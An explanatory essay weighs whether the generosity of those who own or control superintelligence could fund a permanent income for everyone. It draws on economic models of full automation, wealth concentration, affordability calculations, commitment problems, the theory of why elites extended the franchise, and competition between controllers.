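# Whether the generosity of those who control superintelligence would fund a permanent income for everyone

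## What the question assumes

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Combined with capable robots, it could lead to full automation, in which AI and robots can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. The economy might then produce many times what it does today, while most people lost the wages they live on. Much of the income would go to the controllers, the people who own or command the most capable AI, whether founders, shareholders, officials or heads of state. Some writers expect this to turn out well for everyone, because controllers with only a little generosity could support the rest of humanity with a tiny part of their wealth. These writers have in mind a permanent payment, which is a regular, unconditional transfer to every person, with no end date.

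Economists write more often about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about superintelligence. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as the ability of AI systems to perform all tasks that humans can. Wages depend more on the range of tasks AI can do than on how well it does the hardest ones. A system that could prove new theorems but not fix a boiler would still leave work for plumbers. Trammell and Patel (2025), an economist and a podcaster, use the term "full automation" in *Capital in the 22nd Century* for a world where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or at least a close substitute for it. Some people could still work in that world. For example, people might still pay to hear a human violinist, but they would not spend a growing share of their money on human violinists as machine-made music became plentiful.

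### Why machines have raised wages so far

Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as buildings, tools, software and machines. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. According to Trammell and Patel, it has historically ranged between 20 and 40 percent in rich countries.

Labour did not always earn as much as it does now. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by what was scarce. Land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution, and population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Afterwards, machines multiplied much faster than people, so labour became scarce and average pay rose about twentyfold along with output.

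For example, suppose a barber shop has two barbers and two chairs. A third chair adds almost nothing because no barber is free to use it. If every shop in town keeps buying chairs anyway, the rent on a chair falls and the owners bid against one another for barbers, which raises barbers' pay. Chairs and barbers are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

Economists measure how far this holds with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 2 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. In the standard textbook model, where σ is constant, the split of income follows

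$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. Start from a capital share of 40 percent and multiply capital per worker by ten. With σ at 0.5, the capital share drops to about 6 percent. With σ at 2 it climbs to about 68 percent, and another tenfold increase takes it to 87. Everything turns on which side of 1 the elasticity lies.

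The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, has probably been below 1 so far. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. On this point they disagree with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that the savings of the rich have long tended to widen inequality without limit. The more common view is that those savings paid for machines that raised other people's wages.

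### What full automation changes

A robot that cuts hair as well as a person would need no barber to operate it, so a third robot in the barber shop would be as useful as the first as long as there were customers. The barbers' pay would also be capped, because the owner could always rent another robot. Today they could retrain for work that machines do badly, but under full automation no such work would be left, or none important enough to employ many people.

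Korinek writes output today as *A F(K, L)*, where *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour, and production needs both capital and labour. With AGI and robots, output becomes *A F(K, L + M)*, where *M* is machines that can take a worker's place. These machines are added to labour, and their number can grow without limit.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) follows this to its end point. In its model, a person's pay can never exceed the value of the computing power needed to copy that person's work. Labour's share of income is therefore at most *H / (Q + H)*, where *H* is the computing equivalent of all human work and *Q* is the computing power of all machines. As *Q* grows, this fraction shrinks towards zero and capital's share approaches one. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and the world's computers about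 10<sup>21</sup>, and that computers could reach 10<sup>54</sup> in the long run. On those numbers, eight billion brains still have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of today's machines. Knowing how to automate everything would therefore not shift much income from labour to capital until people had built many more machines.

Wages need not fall to near zero when labour's share of income does, and the models disagree about whether they would. Restrepo finds that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because some workers could always leave and produce things the old way, so a competitive market must pay them at least what they would earn by doing so. Restrepo concedes that this fails if those workers need land or energy that the machine economy also uses. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse once machines can do every task, since a worker's labour is then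 worth no more than the capital that could replace it. The models' different starting points explain at least part of the disagreement. Restrepo's economy before AGI runs on human skill alone, whereas workers in Korinek and Suh's model, who are more like real workers, earn high wages because the capital they work with cannot yet operate without them.

Other economists doubt that capital will ever take all income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may push the capital share up but thinks it could settle at 50, 60 or 70 percent. Unless machines replace people perfectly in everything, the share approaches 100 percent only if capital keeps accumulating forever. For that to happen, the return on capital must always cover depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Fast progress makes this harder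 because each new generation of machines makes the last obsolete.

Some tasks may also stay human. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that a single essential physical task that machines cannot do is enough to keep labour's share of income at a fixed positive level, provided that spending divides between mental and physical work in constant proportions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is humans checking what machines produce. Korinek lists childcare, sport, religion and AI oversight among the jobs that might survive, but expects most such niches to erode.

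These objections matter more than they may seem to, because everyone in this debate assumes the economy will grow enormously. Labour now gets a little over half of business income in the United States. If the economy became 100 times larger, workers as a group would earn less than today only if their share fell below about half of one percent. At Albrecht's 30 or 40 percent they would be enormously richer, and although the gains might go to a few stars, it would be hard to imagine most people depending on gifts. The permanent payment becomes indispensable only if labour's share falls close to zero.

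Recent statistics are weak evidence of how close that is. The US labour share fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). It was 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). But the decline began decades before modern AI, and an August 2026 report by GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. A June 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects the claim that the labour share is falling and that AI is making the decline worse.

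### Who owns the capital now

If income comes to depend on ownership, everyone will start from the present distribution of wealth. Trammell and Patel report that the American Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

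Figures for total wealth understate the problem, because much of what poorer households own is their home. A modest house does not become more productive when robots arrive, but company shares probably do, and they are far more unequally distributed than wealth as a whole. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households hold 54 percent of publicly traded stock, the next 9 percent hold 39 percent, the next 40 percent hold 6 percent, and the bottom half hold 1 percent. The average household in the top 1 percent therefore owns about 2,700 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares.

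Trammell and Patel estimate the Gini coefficient for shares at well over 0.9. The highest figure ever recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Young private companies, where much of the new AI wealth is appearing, have even fewer owners.

The gap between rich and poor countries might also become harder to close. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and putting underused labour to work with it. This stops working once labour is no longer scarce, and Trammell and Patel expect national incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country starts with. A payment to "everyone" would have to reach billions of people who own no shares in the leading companies and cannot vote in the countries that host them.

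### The forms a payment could take

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals by how much control they give people over the assets that produce the income. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone regular cash with no conditions. Universal basic services are free public services that cover all basic needs, including food and housing. Universal basic capital gives each person income-earning assets of their own, with or without the right to sell them. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for dividends, as in Alaska, or for services, as in Norway. Philanthropy is voluntary giving by the owners of the assets.

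Only philanthropy depends on private generosity in the ordinary sense. But if the officials who control superintelligence no longer need their citizens' work or consent, a state benefit is also a kind of gift, and may be as easy to withdraw as philanthropy.

A promise to share the proceeds of superintelligence faces the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making a promise believable when the person making it will later be free to break it. A founder who makes this promise today still needs employees, customers and the goodwill of governments, but may need none of them when it is time to keep it. The problem remains even if the founder is sincere, because people change their minds and companies and countries come under new control.

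### When the question arises

Generosity can decide the outcome only if three conditions hold. First, the AI has to do what its controllers want. Second, humans have to stay in charge of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and also absorb a growing share of resources themselves. Human owners may then have much less to give away. Third, owners have to keep their claims, or those claims have to pass to some other human controller, and whether this would happen is disputed.

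The question assumes very large growth. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Thread 415* (2026), envisions an economy 100 times or even a million times its present size. Alexander argues that without a transformation on that scale, human labour does not become obsolete and nobody needs the payment for that reason. Nobody knows how likely the remaining futures are. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander calls the worlds in which a few oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and unlimited plenty.

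Many people could lose their wages long before the economy is rich enough to make supporting them trivial. In the baseline scenario that Korinek reports from work with Suh, wages collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. At that rate, output takes about 28 years to grow a hundredfold.

### Affordability, willingness and durability

If all the conditions hold, whether the payment would be affordable depends on its cost relative to total output in the same year. Affordability doesn't establish that the controllers would choose to pay, which depends on their motives and the pressures on them, or that the payment would last, which depends on what stops them or their successors from ending it.

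The three are easy to confuse. In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine calculates what would happen if 1 percent of American billionaires' wealth went to people abroad. After that wealth had doubled sixteen times, the 1 percent would provide the equivalent of half a million dollars for every person on Earth. The calculation is sound about affordability, but it assumes a willingness to give the 1 percent, which no amount of growth guarantees. Korinek treats the two separately, proposing that "a small sliver" of the new output go to displaced workers but immediately adding that politics may stand in the way.

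Durability is a harder standard than either, because a permanent payment must continue every year. If it had a 99 percent chance of continuing each year, it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. People who had long since lost any other way to earn a living would bear all of that risk.

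## The case that slight generosity would be enough

Around the start of 2026, many well-paid people in Silicon Valley feared that they had only a few years left to get rich. They thought that once AI did all the work, nobody could earn a fortune, and anyone who wasn't already rich would be stuck in a "permanent underclass". Scott Alexander wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* to talk them out of this fear. Alexander argued that even if a few oligarchs owned everything, other people would be fine, because at least some of the oligarchs would give to charity. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth, so Alexander concluded that the worst case would be owning "a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

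The moon was a joke, but the scenario would allow much larger gifts. In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander counted about 3,000 billionaires in the world and 400 billion stars in our galaxy. If the billionaires divided up the galaxy and gave away 1 percent of it, there would be roughly one star for every two of the other 8.3 billion people. If they gave away 10 percent, each person would get almost five stars.

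### The argument in percentages

Alexander restated the argument more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in the stock market today would have $2.5 million, which would bring in $100,000 a year at a 4 percent return. This assumes that share prices keep pace with the economy, but they might not if new companies displace the ones people can buy into now. The many people who own no shares would also gain nothing from rising share prices.

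For people without savings, Alexander's answer is redistribution. After hundredfold growth, which is about the scale of the Industrial Revolution, 1 percent of wealth would be enough to keep them as well off as they are today. After millionfold growth, which would probably involve settling the solar system, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. In the hundredfold case, charity alone would be enough even if its share fell by half, and government alone would be enough even if its share fell by 96 percent.

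On these figures, people would not have to become more generous than they are now. If American governments kept redistributing 25 percent of income after the economy grew a hundredfold, they would redistribute 25 times today's output each year, or about $2.4 million per person. The 2 percent for charity is a national average, and the people who end up in control may give less. Alexander is optimistic about them because many people getting rich from AI have expressed interest in giving on this scale.

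Alexander's claim is only about absolute living standards. In the same post, he lists coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny number of people as serious concerns for democracy and freedom. He also warns of a very bad time for people in the first industries to be automated.

Alexander compares redistributing 1 percent of wealth with percentages of income, but giving away 1 percent of one's wealth once is different from giving away 1 percent of one's income every year. The difference shrinks under full automation, when nearly all income comes from assets. Whoever receives a typical 1 percent of the assets then also receives about 1 percent of the income from then on.

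### The required share

The required share is the cost of the permanent payment divided by total output in the same year:

$$\text{required share} = \frac{b \times N}{g \times Y_0}$$

Here *b* is the yearly payment per person, *N* is the number of recipients, *Y*<sub>0</sub> is today's yearly output, and *g* is the growth factor, meaning how many times larger the economy is than today's. All amounts are in today's prices.

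Alexander's two percentages both amount to today's entire economic output, which is 1 percent of an economy 100 times larger and 0.0001 percent of one a million times larger. The payment per person would be today's output divided by today's population.

That amount depends on whose output is divided and among whom. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the United States to produce $32.64 trillion in 2026 and the world just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which compiles the Fund's October forecasts. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates that the United States had about 342.6 million people in July. Dividing US output by that population gives $95,300 per person a year, or $381,000 for a family of four. This is more than the average American has to spend today, since output also includes investment and public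 services.

The result for the whole world is far lower. United Nations projections, reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), put the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026, which makes output per person about $15,400. A dollar buys more in poor countries. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) adjusts for this and values world output in 2026 at about $223 trillion, or $26,800 per person. On either measure, 1 percent after hundredfold growth would lift billions of people out of poverty, but most people in rich countries would consider it a large drop in income.

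The required share for three sizes of payment, at market exchange rates, would be:

| Yearly payment per person | US, today's output | US, 100 times larger | World, today's output | World, 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 0.10% | 65% | 0.65% |
| $25,000 | 26% | 0.26% | 162% | 1.6% |
| $95,300 | 100% | 1.0% | 618% | 6.2% |

The row for $25,000 shows how much the affordability of a permanent income depends on growth. Governments would have to roughly double what they redistribute to pay every American that amount today. Paying it to everyone on Earth would take 62 percent more than the world now produces, so no amount of generosity could fund it. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, the same payment would cost 1.6 percent of world output, less than the share of income that Americans now give to charity.

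The world economy would have to grow about 620-fold for 1 percent of its output to give everyone in the world the American figure. The payment also depends on where the growth happens. If only the American economy grew a hundredfold, and Americans shared 1 percent of it with the whole world, each person would get about $3,900 a year.

The number of recipients will also grow, with the UN projecting that world population will rise by 0.83 percent in 2026 and pass ten billion by 2058. Output is growing faster, and the IMF forecasts growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). At those two rates, the share required for a fixed payment per person would halve about every 31 years. If output instead grew by 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the share would halve about every four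 and a half years.

Population could also grow much faster than projected. In an earlier essay, Alexander imagines artificial wombs and robot nannies that would let one person have thousands or even millions of children. If each child received a full payment, a few parents could use up any budget, so somebody would have to limit how many children qualify. A universal payment might therefore require giving the controllers some authority over reproduction, which is an uncomfortable prospect.

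The calculation also keeps the payment at today's standard of living while the economy grows. If the payment had to keep up with the economy, growth would not reduce the share of output needed to fund it. Paying everyone a tenth of average output per person takes a tenth of total output, whether the economy is the size of today's or a million times larger. Slight generosity could keep everyone comfortable by today's standards, but it couldn't stop them from falling further and further behind the owners.

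Whether this matters depends on what the extra wealth can buy. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, responds to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which owners of today's wealth end up with most of the galaxies. The post accepts that everyone in the scenario would be rich by 2026 standards and ranks that future among the best 5 percent of the outcomes its author expects. It still objects to the inequality, because energy and computing power may buy extra years of life almost in proportion, whereas a larger mansion soon stops adding much to anyone's life. The owner of one galaxy might therefore die about a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. This is a good reason to care about inequality in a very rich world, but it does not cast doubt on the claim that a small gift could keep everyone out of poverty.

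### Laine's sixteen doublings

In Laine's calculation, 1 percent of American billionaires' wealth would provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth after sixteen doublings. This requires much more growth than Alexander's calculation because far fewer people give.

The figures are consistent. Giving $500,000 to each of 8.3 billion people costs $4,150 trillion. If that is 1 percent of the billionaires' wealth, they own $415,000 trillion. Sixteen doublings multiply a sum by 65,536, so they must have started with about $6.3 trillion, a fifth of annual US output. The result does not depend much on this starting point, because if the billionaires had half as much, one more doubling would make up the difference.

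Without any growth, 1 percent of $6.3 trillion is $63 billion, or about $7.60 for each person in the world. After hundredfold growth, each person's share would be $760, paid once, or about $30 a year if invested at a 4 percent return. In Alexander's version, the same growth and the same 1 percent give every American $95,300 a year. The amounts differ because Alexander takes 1 percent of everything in the country and shares it among its people, while Laine takes 1 percent from a small group and shares it with the world.

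Laine's billionaires could fund the income with less growth if their share of all wealth rose. That is likely in any world where most people depend on gifts, because the reason they depend on them is that a few people own nearly everything. In the extreme case, where the controllers own the whole economy, 1 percent of their wealth is 1 percent of all wealth, and Alexander's arithmetic applies.

If the billionaires' wealth grows only as fast as the economy, the time sixteen doublings would take depends on the economy's growth rate. At 3 percent a year, roughly the present rate for the world, wealth doubles every 23 years, and sixteen doublings take 375 years. At 30 percent, they take 42 years. Laine had in mind a doubling time of months. Sixteen doublings would take four years if each took three months, and eight years if each took six. A family whose wages had just vanished might get through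 four years on savings and unemployment benefits, but not 42.

The $500,000 is also a one-off gift. To live on it indefinitely, people would have to invest it and spend only the return, which at Albrecht's 3 to 5 percent would be $15,000 to $25,000 a year. The lower figure is close to today's world output per person. Some people would spend or lose the principal, and children born later would have only what their parents passed on.

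In a boom the return could be far higher, so the controllers might need to be generous only briefly. In his earlier essay, Alexander imagines a period when investments multiply a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Anyone who invested half of it would have $25 million at the start of the second year. If growth were anything like that fast, one or two years of payments would be enough to make people independent, provided they could invest on the same terms as everyone else and nobody later took their assets away.

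### The most generous owner

So far the sums have treated the controllers as if they all gave the same percentage, but some people give away half of what they have and others give nothing. Let *w*<sub>i</sub> be the share of total output that goes to controller *i*, and *f*<sub>i</sub> the fraction of it that this controller gives away. Total giving, as a share of output, is then

$$G = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

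and the payment is fully funded if *G* is at least as large as the required share. A single donor can reach this total alone. Suppose five owners divide the American economy after hundredfold growth, when a payment of $95,300 per person requires 1 percent of output:

| Owner | Share of output | Fraction given away | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 0% | 0% |
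| C | 20% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| E | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.12% |

Owners A, B and C have 85 percent of the economy and give almost nothing, yet every American receives about $106,700 a year. Owner D provides nearly all of it by giving away a tenth, the same fraction that Amodei has pledged. The result therefore depends on the most generous large owner, who could be much more generous than the average owner. After millionfold growth, D could fund the $95,300 with 0.001 percent of income, which is equivalent to $10 a year for someone who earns $1 million.

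Having several owners also makes it more likely that at least one will be willing to fund the payment alone. If each has a 20 percent chance of being that generous, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* owners is generous enough is 1 − 0.8<sup>n</sup>, which is 67 percent with five owners and 89 percent with ten. The chances would not be independent, since founders of AI companies know one another, read the same things and answer to similar investors. If either all of them were generous enough or none were, the probability would stay at 20 percent regardless of the number of owners.

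The willing owner must also be able to reach the people who need help. Vegetarians give up a little for animals that can do nothing for them in return, which is encouraging, but they have not freed the animals on other people's farms. Owner D can send money to anyone with a bank account, but if owner A controlled a territory and blocked payments from outside, D's money could not reach the people there.

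An owner who gives away some income grows more slowly than owners who reinvest everything, but can still give more each year. Suppose all five owners earn 18 percent a year, D gives away a tenth of this income and reinvests the rest, and the others reinvest everything. D's share of the economy then halves in about 45 years, but D's income, and with it the yearly gift, grows about 860-fold over the same period. A payment fixed at today's standard of living would become easier for D to fund every year, even as D's share of the economy became small.

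A takeover would do much more damage. If A seized D's assets and went on giving nothing, total giving would drop to 0.12 percent of output, and the yearly payment would fall from $106,700 to about $11,400, even though nobody had become less generous. The higher payment lasts only as long as D keeps control of the assets and passes them to someone equally willing to give.

### Divided control, or one controller who cares a little

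The argument that relies on the most generous owner therefore works only while several owners hold large fortunes and none can seize the others' wealth. Alexander considers this plausible in an earlier essay. A few big AI companies might hold one another in check, or many smaller institutions might run open-source AI, so that no group could gain enough power to overthrow the government.

Voters would then still have political power, and the payment would not have to come from charity. Alexander expects voters to be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats" than with today's rich, whose investments still help the economy grow. He considers it pretty likely that governments would step in. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argues that people now defend inequality as a reward for hard work, or tolerate it because they hope to get rich themselves, and that neither reason would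 hold once AI did all the work.

If control were divided, even owners who are not generous might provide for other people. In one of Alexander's scenarios, each plutocrat rules a different colony world, and they compete for residents by offering better living conditions. This competition would depend on people being free to leave and on owners wanting human residents rather than being content with robots.

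If one person or one government controlled everything, they could fund the American payment with 1 percent of output after hundredfold growth, a smaller share than the tenth of income that owner D would have to give. But all giving would depend on that controller, so nobody else could step in if they refused.

Such a controller would be better off paying if they cared about each stranger's well-being even one 150-billionth as much as their own. This estimate relies on a common assumption in economics, that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so losing 1 percent hurts about as much at any level of wealth. Giving up 1 percent would then lower the controller's well-being by about 0.01 units, while raising incomes from $1,000 to $95,300 would add about 4.6 units for each of 342.6 million people. Further growth would lower the threshold.

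Real sympathy does not add up across millions of strangers the way it does in this model. Under the model's assumptions, someone who earned $1 billion a year and cared about each stranger a hundred-thousandth as much as about themselves would keep $100 million and give $900 million to people living on $1,000 a year. Very few people with incomes that large give away 90% of them. The model is probably right about the direction, though, because almost everyone is more willing to help when they have to give up less to do so.

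A controller who is completely indifferent to other people, or who would rather see them poor, will not fund the income, however cheap growth makes it. If there are several owners, the optimist only has to believe that one of the larger ones is neither, but if there is a sole controller, the optimist has to believe it of that person and every successor.

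## The case that generosity cannot be relied on

Alexander expects people without wages to be fine because at least some of those who control superintelligence will be kind. So far, though, governments and employers have also had selfish reasons to look after people. *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (2025), from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series The Intelligence Curse, argues that these reasons have mattered a great deal and that full automation would remove them. Laine himself calculates that a permanent income for everyone could become affordable, so the disagreement is mostly about whether anyone would choose to pay it and keep paying it.

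### What people have had to bargain with

Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to treat their people better over the past few centuries. The Enlightenment changed what people valued. Economic growth let states afford to help the poor, which would have bankrupted most pre-industrial societies. And states that wanted to be strong needed skilled workers, prosperous taxpayers and soldiers. AI would make helping people even cheaper, and its effect on values is hard to predict, but it would end the state's need for its people.

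A government that builds a school today can expect to collect more tax when the pupils grow up. If AI did all the work, the pupils would never earn a taxable wage, and the government would get more for its money by building data centres. Employers would also have less reason to spend on people. Software companies have done their engineers' laundry and hired Michelin-starred chefs to feed them, because good engineers are scarce and can leave for a competitor. A company with an AI that is an excellent engineer could copy it instead of competing for staff.

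People would also lose the power to bargain by refusing to work or fight. A strike in an important industry or a threatened mutiny can force a government to negotiate because nobody else can do the work. Drago and Laine compare the result to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue have little reason to invest in their citizens. They expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil eventually runs out and people are still needed to extract it.

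Owners would not need ordinary people as customers. An owner who gives people $100 to spend in the owner's shops gets the $100 back but has $100 less in goods, which amounts to giving the goods away. Owners could trade with one another instead. Drago and Laine imagine an economy that produces energy, robots and perhaps colonies on Mars, and sells very little to ordinary people.

All this shows that people would lose one source of support, but they might still have others. Drago and Laine sometimes write that powerful organisations never care about anyone out of goodness. That is hard to reconcile with their own list, which includes changed values, or with governments' support for disabled people who will never work. Kindness would also need to account for much less redistribution than leverage has. On the figures in *Open Thread 415*, even if self-interest explained 24 of the 25 percentage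 points of income that American governments redistribute, the remaining point would still fund Alexander's payment after hundredfold growth. It is unclear whether that last point would survive on its own, or whether it too reflects a habit that people formed while they needed one another.

### Why elites gave poor people the vote

Citizens of democracies would still have the vote. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) try to explain how citizens got it. Nineteenth-century elites let the poor vote even though they must have expected poor voters to tax them. This is puzzling because the elites could have bought off a revolt with temporary payments, which would have cost them less.

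The two economists answer that the poor would not have believed the payments would last. *A Theory of Political Transitions* adds that the poor are most able to threaten a revolution during a crisis, so the elite could stop paying once the crisis passed. Extending the vote solved this commitment problem because poor voters could then set taxes themselves, even when there was no threat of revolution.

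In the model, a poor person earns *y* a year, and the most that the elite can transfer to them through taxes is *T*. Each year there is a probability *q* that the poor are organised enough to revolt successfully. The elite pays only in those years. If the poor value next year's income at *β* times this year's, then an offer of transfers, made when revolt is possible, is worth as much to them as a steady income of

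$$y + T\,[1 - \beta(1-q)]$$

whereas democracy would be worth *y + T*. They accept the transfers only if the offer is worth at least as much as what they would have after a revolution, which destroys part of the economy but lets them seize the rest.

Suppose each poor person earns $10,000 a year, and the elite offers each of them another $10,000 in any year when revolt is possible. A revolution would leave each poor person with $14,000 a year, and people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the offer is worth only $11,450 a year. The poor would rather revolt, so the elite gives them the vote, which is worth $20,000 a year because they then receive the transfer every year. If revolt is possible in half of all years, the offer is worth $15,250 a year and the poor accept it. They start accepting it when revolt is possible in about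 37 percent of years. A frequent threat makes democracy less likely because it makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

In the model, if the poor can never revolt, the elite gives them nothing and keeps the vote to itself. The poor then have only their own income, *y*, and full automation would shrink that too, since most of what they own is the ability to work.

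The British record fits the theory fairly well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots, and Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, told Parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More riots came just before the Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands also introduced democratic reforms after revolutions broke out in France and Germany in 1848.

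Fear was probably not the only reason elites extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that changed values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class all seem to have helped, especially in winning the vote for women. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* adds that, according to later research, states could not collect redistributive taxes on the necessary scale before they extended the vote. Nineteenth-century elites may therefore have been unable to buy peace with large transfers. Today's governments already have the tax offices, so they would not face that obstacle.

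### When nobody can revolt

Drago and Laine doubt that threats of revolt could protect people once governments have advanced AI. A government that can watch everyone would discover most plots early, and one with cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising without needing soldiers to fire on a crowd. Even if a revolt won concessions, the government might later return to repression. They conclude that autocracies with this technology would neglect their people and that democracy is probably necessary to prevent it.

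In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the outlook is more hopeful in a country that is already a democracy, because poor voters go on setting taxes even if they could never revolt again. But this follows from the assumption that nobody can take the vote back once the elite has granted it. The economists know that coups happen, but defend the assumption by arguing that shutting people out of politics is difficult once parties have formed. Part of the difficulty is finding enough officials, police and soldiers who will go along with it, and AI could do their jobs. Laine calls democracy the best thing in people's favour, but estimates that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

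The model also cannot show that slight generosity would fail, because everyone in it cares only about their own income. Even a little sympathy could change the result, as in the earlier calculation for a sole controller. The theory does show that a promise from selfish people offers little assurance if nobody can hold them to it.

### Competition between controllers

A generous controller might still hesitate to pay if rivals did not pay. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind states that let the companies reinvest the money. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which McInnes and colleagues model how technology limits the kinds of society that can survive. In their model, states can choose only among societies strong enough to withstand their neighbours. Industry made educated and prosperous societies strong, so competition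 pushed welfare up. If a new technology made a harsher kind of society the strongest, other states would have to copy it or risk defeat, even if the same technology could have given everyone a better life.

Bronze was once so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and power became concentrated among them. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and afterwards both power and wealth became less concentrated. A robot army would resemble the charioteers in that a small group could field it without anyone else's help.

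How far a generous controller would fall behind a rival depends on the size of the payment. Suppose two controllers start with equal wealth and earn returns of 18 percent a year. One reinvests all of its returns. The other spends 1 percent of its first year's returns on an income for everyone else, pays the same amount every year after that, and reinvests the rest. Because the payment stays fixed while the payer's wealth grows, the payer never falls more than 1 percent behind the rival. It reaches each level of wealth about three weeks later, a delay that seems unlikely to decide many contests.

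Paying early would be much more expensive. A payment of $25,000 to every American would take 26 percent of today's output, and a controller who gave up 26 percent of the first year's returns to fund it would fall about 26 percent behind, a lag of nearly two years. Two years could easily decide a race to build superintelligence. The competition argument is therefore strongest during the transition, before growth makes the payment cheap.

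A payment that kept pace with the economy would cost more in the end. A controller who gave up 1 percent of returns every year would be 14 percent poorer after a century than a rival who gave up nothing. A payment meant only to keep people at today's standard of living could also grow with the economy if controllers bid up the price of land and energy. Growing food takes land that could hold solar panels for a data centre, so the cost of keeping a person alive might rise too.

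Controllers could avoid this competitive pressure by agreeing that each of them will pay, though they would need a way to catch cheats. A single controller would have no rivals, but the argument that the most generous controller would fund everyone's income assumes that there are several, who would compete with one another.

### Generosity in a different culture

Alexander's prediction also assumes that future controllers will feel about strangers roughly as today's donors do. One critic replies that kindness to distant strangers depends on culture, that superintelligence will probably change culture a great deal, and that nobody can confidently say whether such kindness would survive.

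People have adjusted their morals to suit their interests before. Christian Europeans had long been reluctant to enslave other Christians, but once they wanted labour for American plantations, they found religious excuses for enslaving Africans and for keeping them enslaved after converting them. A few decades after full automation, owners might similarly start asking why they should support so many useless people. If recipients protested at a cut, the owners might take it as ingratitude and cut the payment again.

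Planters had a strong reason to invent excuses for slavery because it made them rich. Someone who controlled superintelligence, by contrast, would save almost nothing by cancelling a payment that cost 0.0001 percent of their wealth. They would need some other motive, and the most likely is probably a desire for obedience. They might, for example, halve the payments of people whose politics they disliked. A worker can leave an employer who does this, but people living on a gift provide nothing that they could withhold in response.

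In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with an observation that people seem to want a generous welfare state less than they used to. He hopes this is because they think they don't have enough themselves, in which case abundance would make them more generous, but he expects this to help only up to a point. This is an impression of current politics, and it is weak evidence of how anyone would behave after hundredfold growth.

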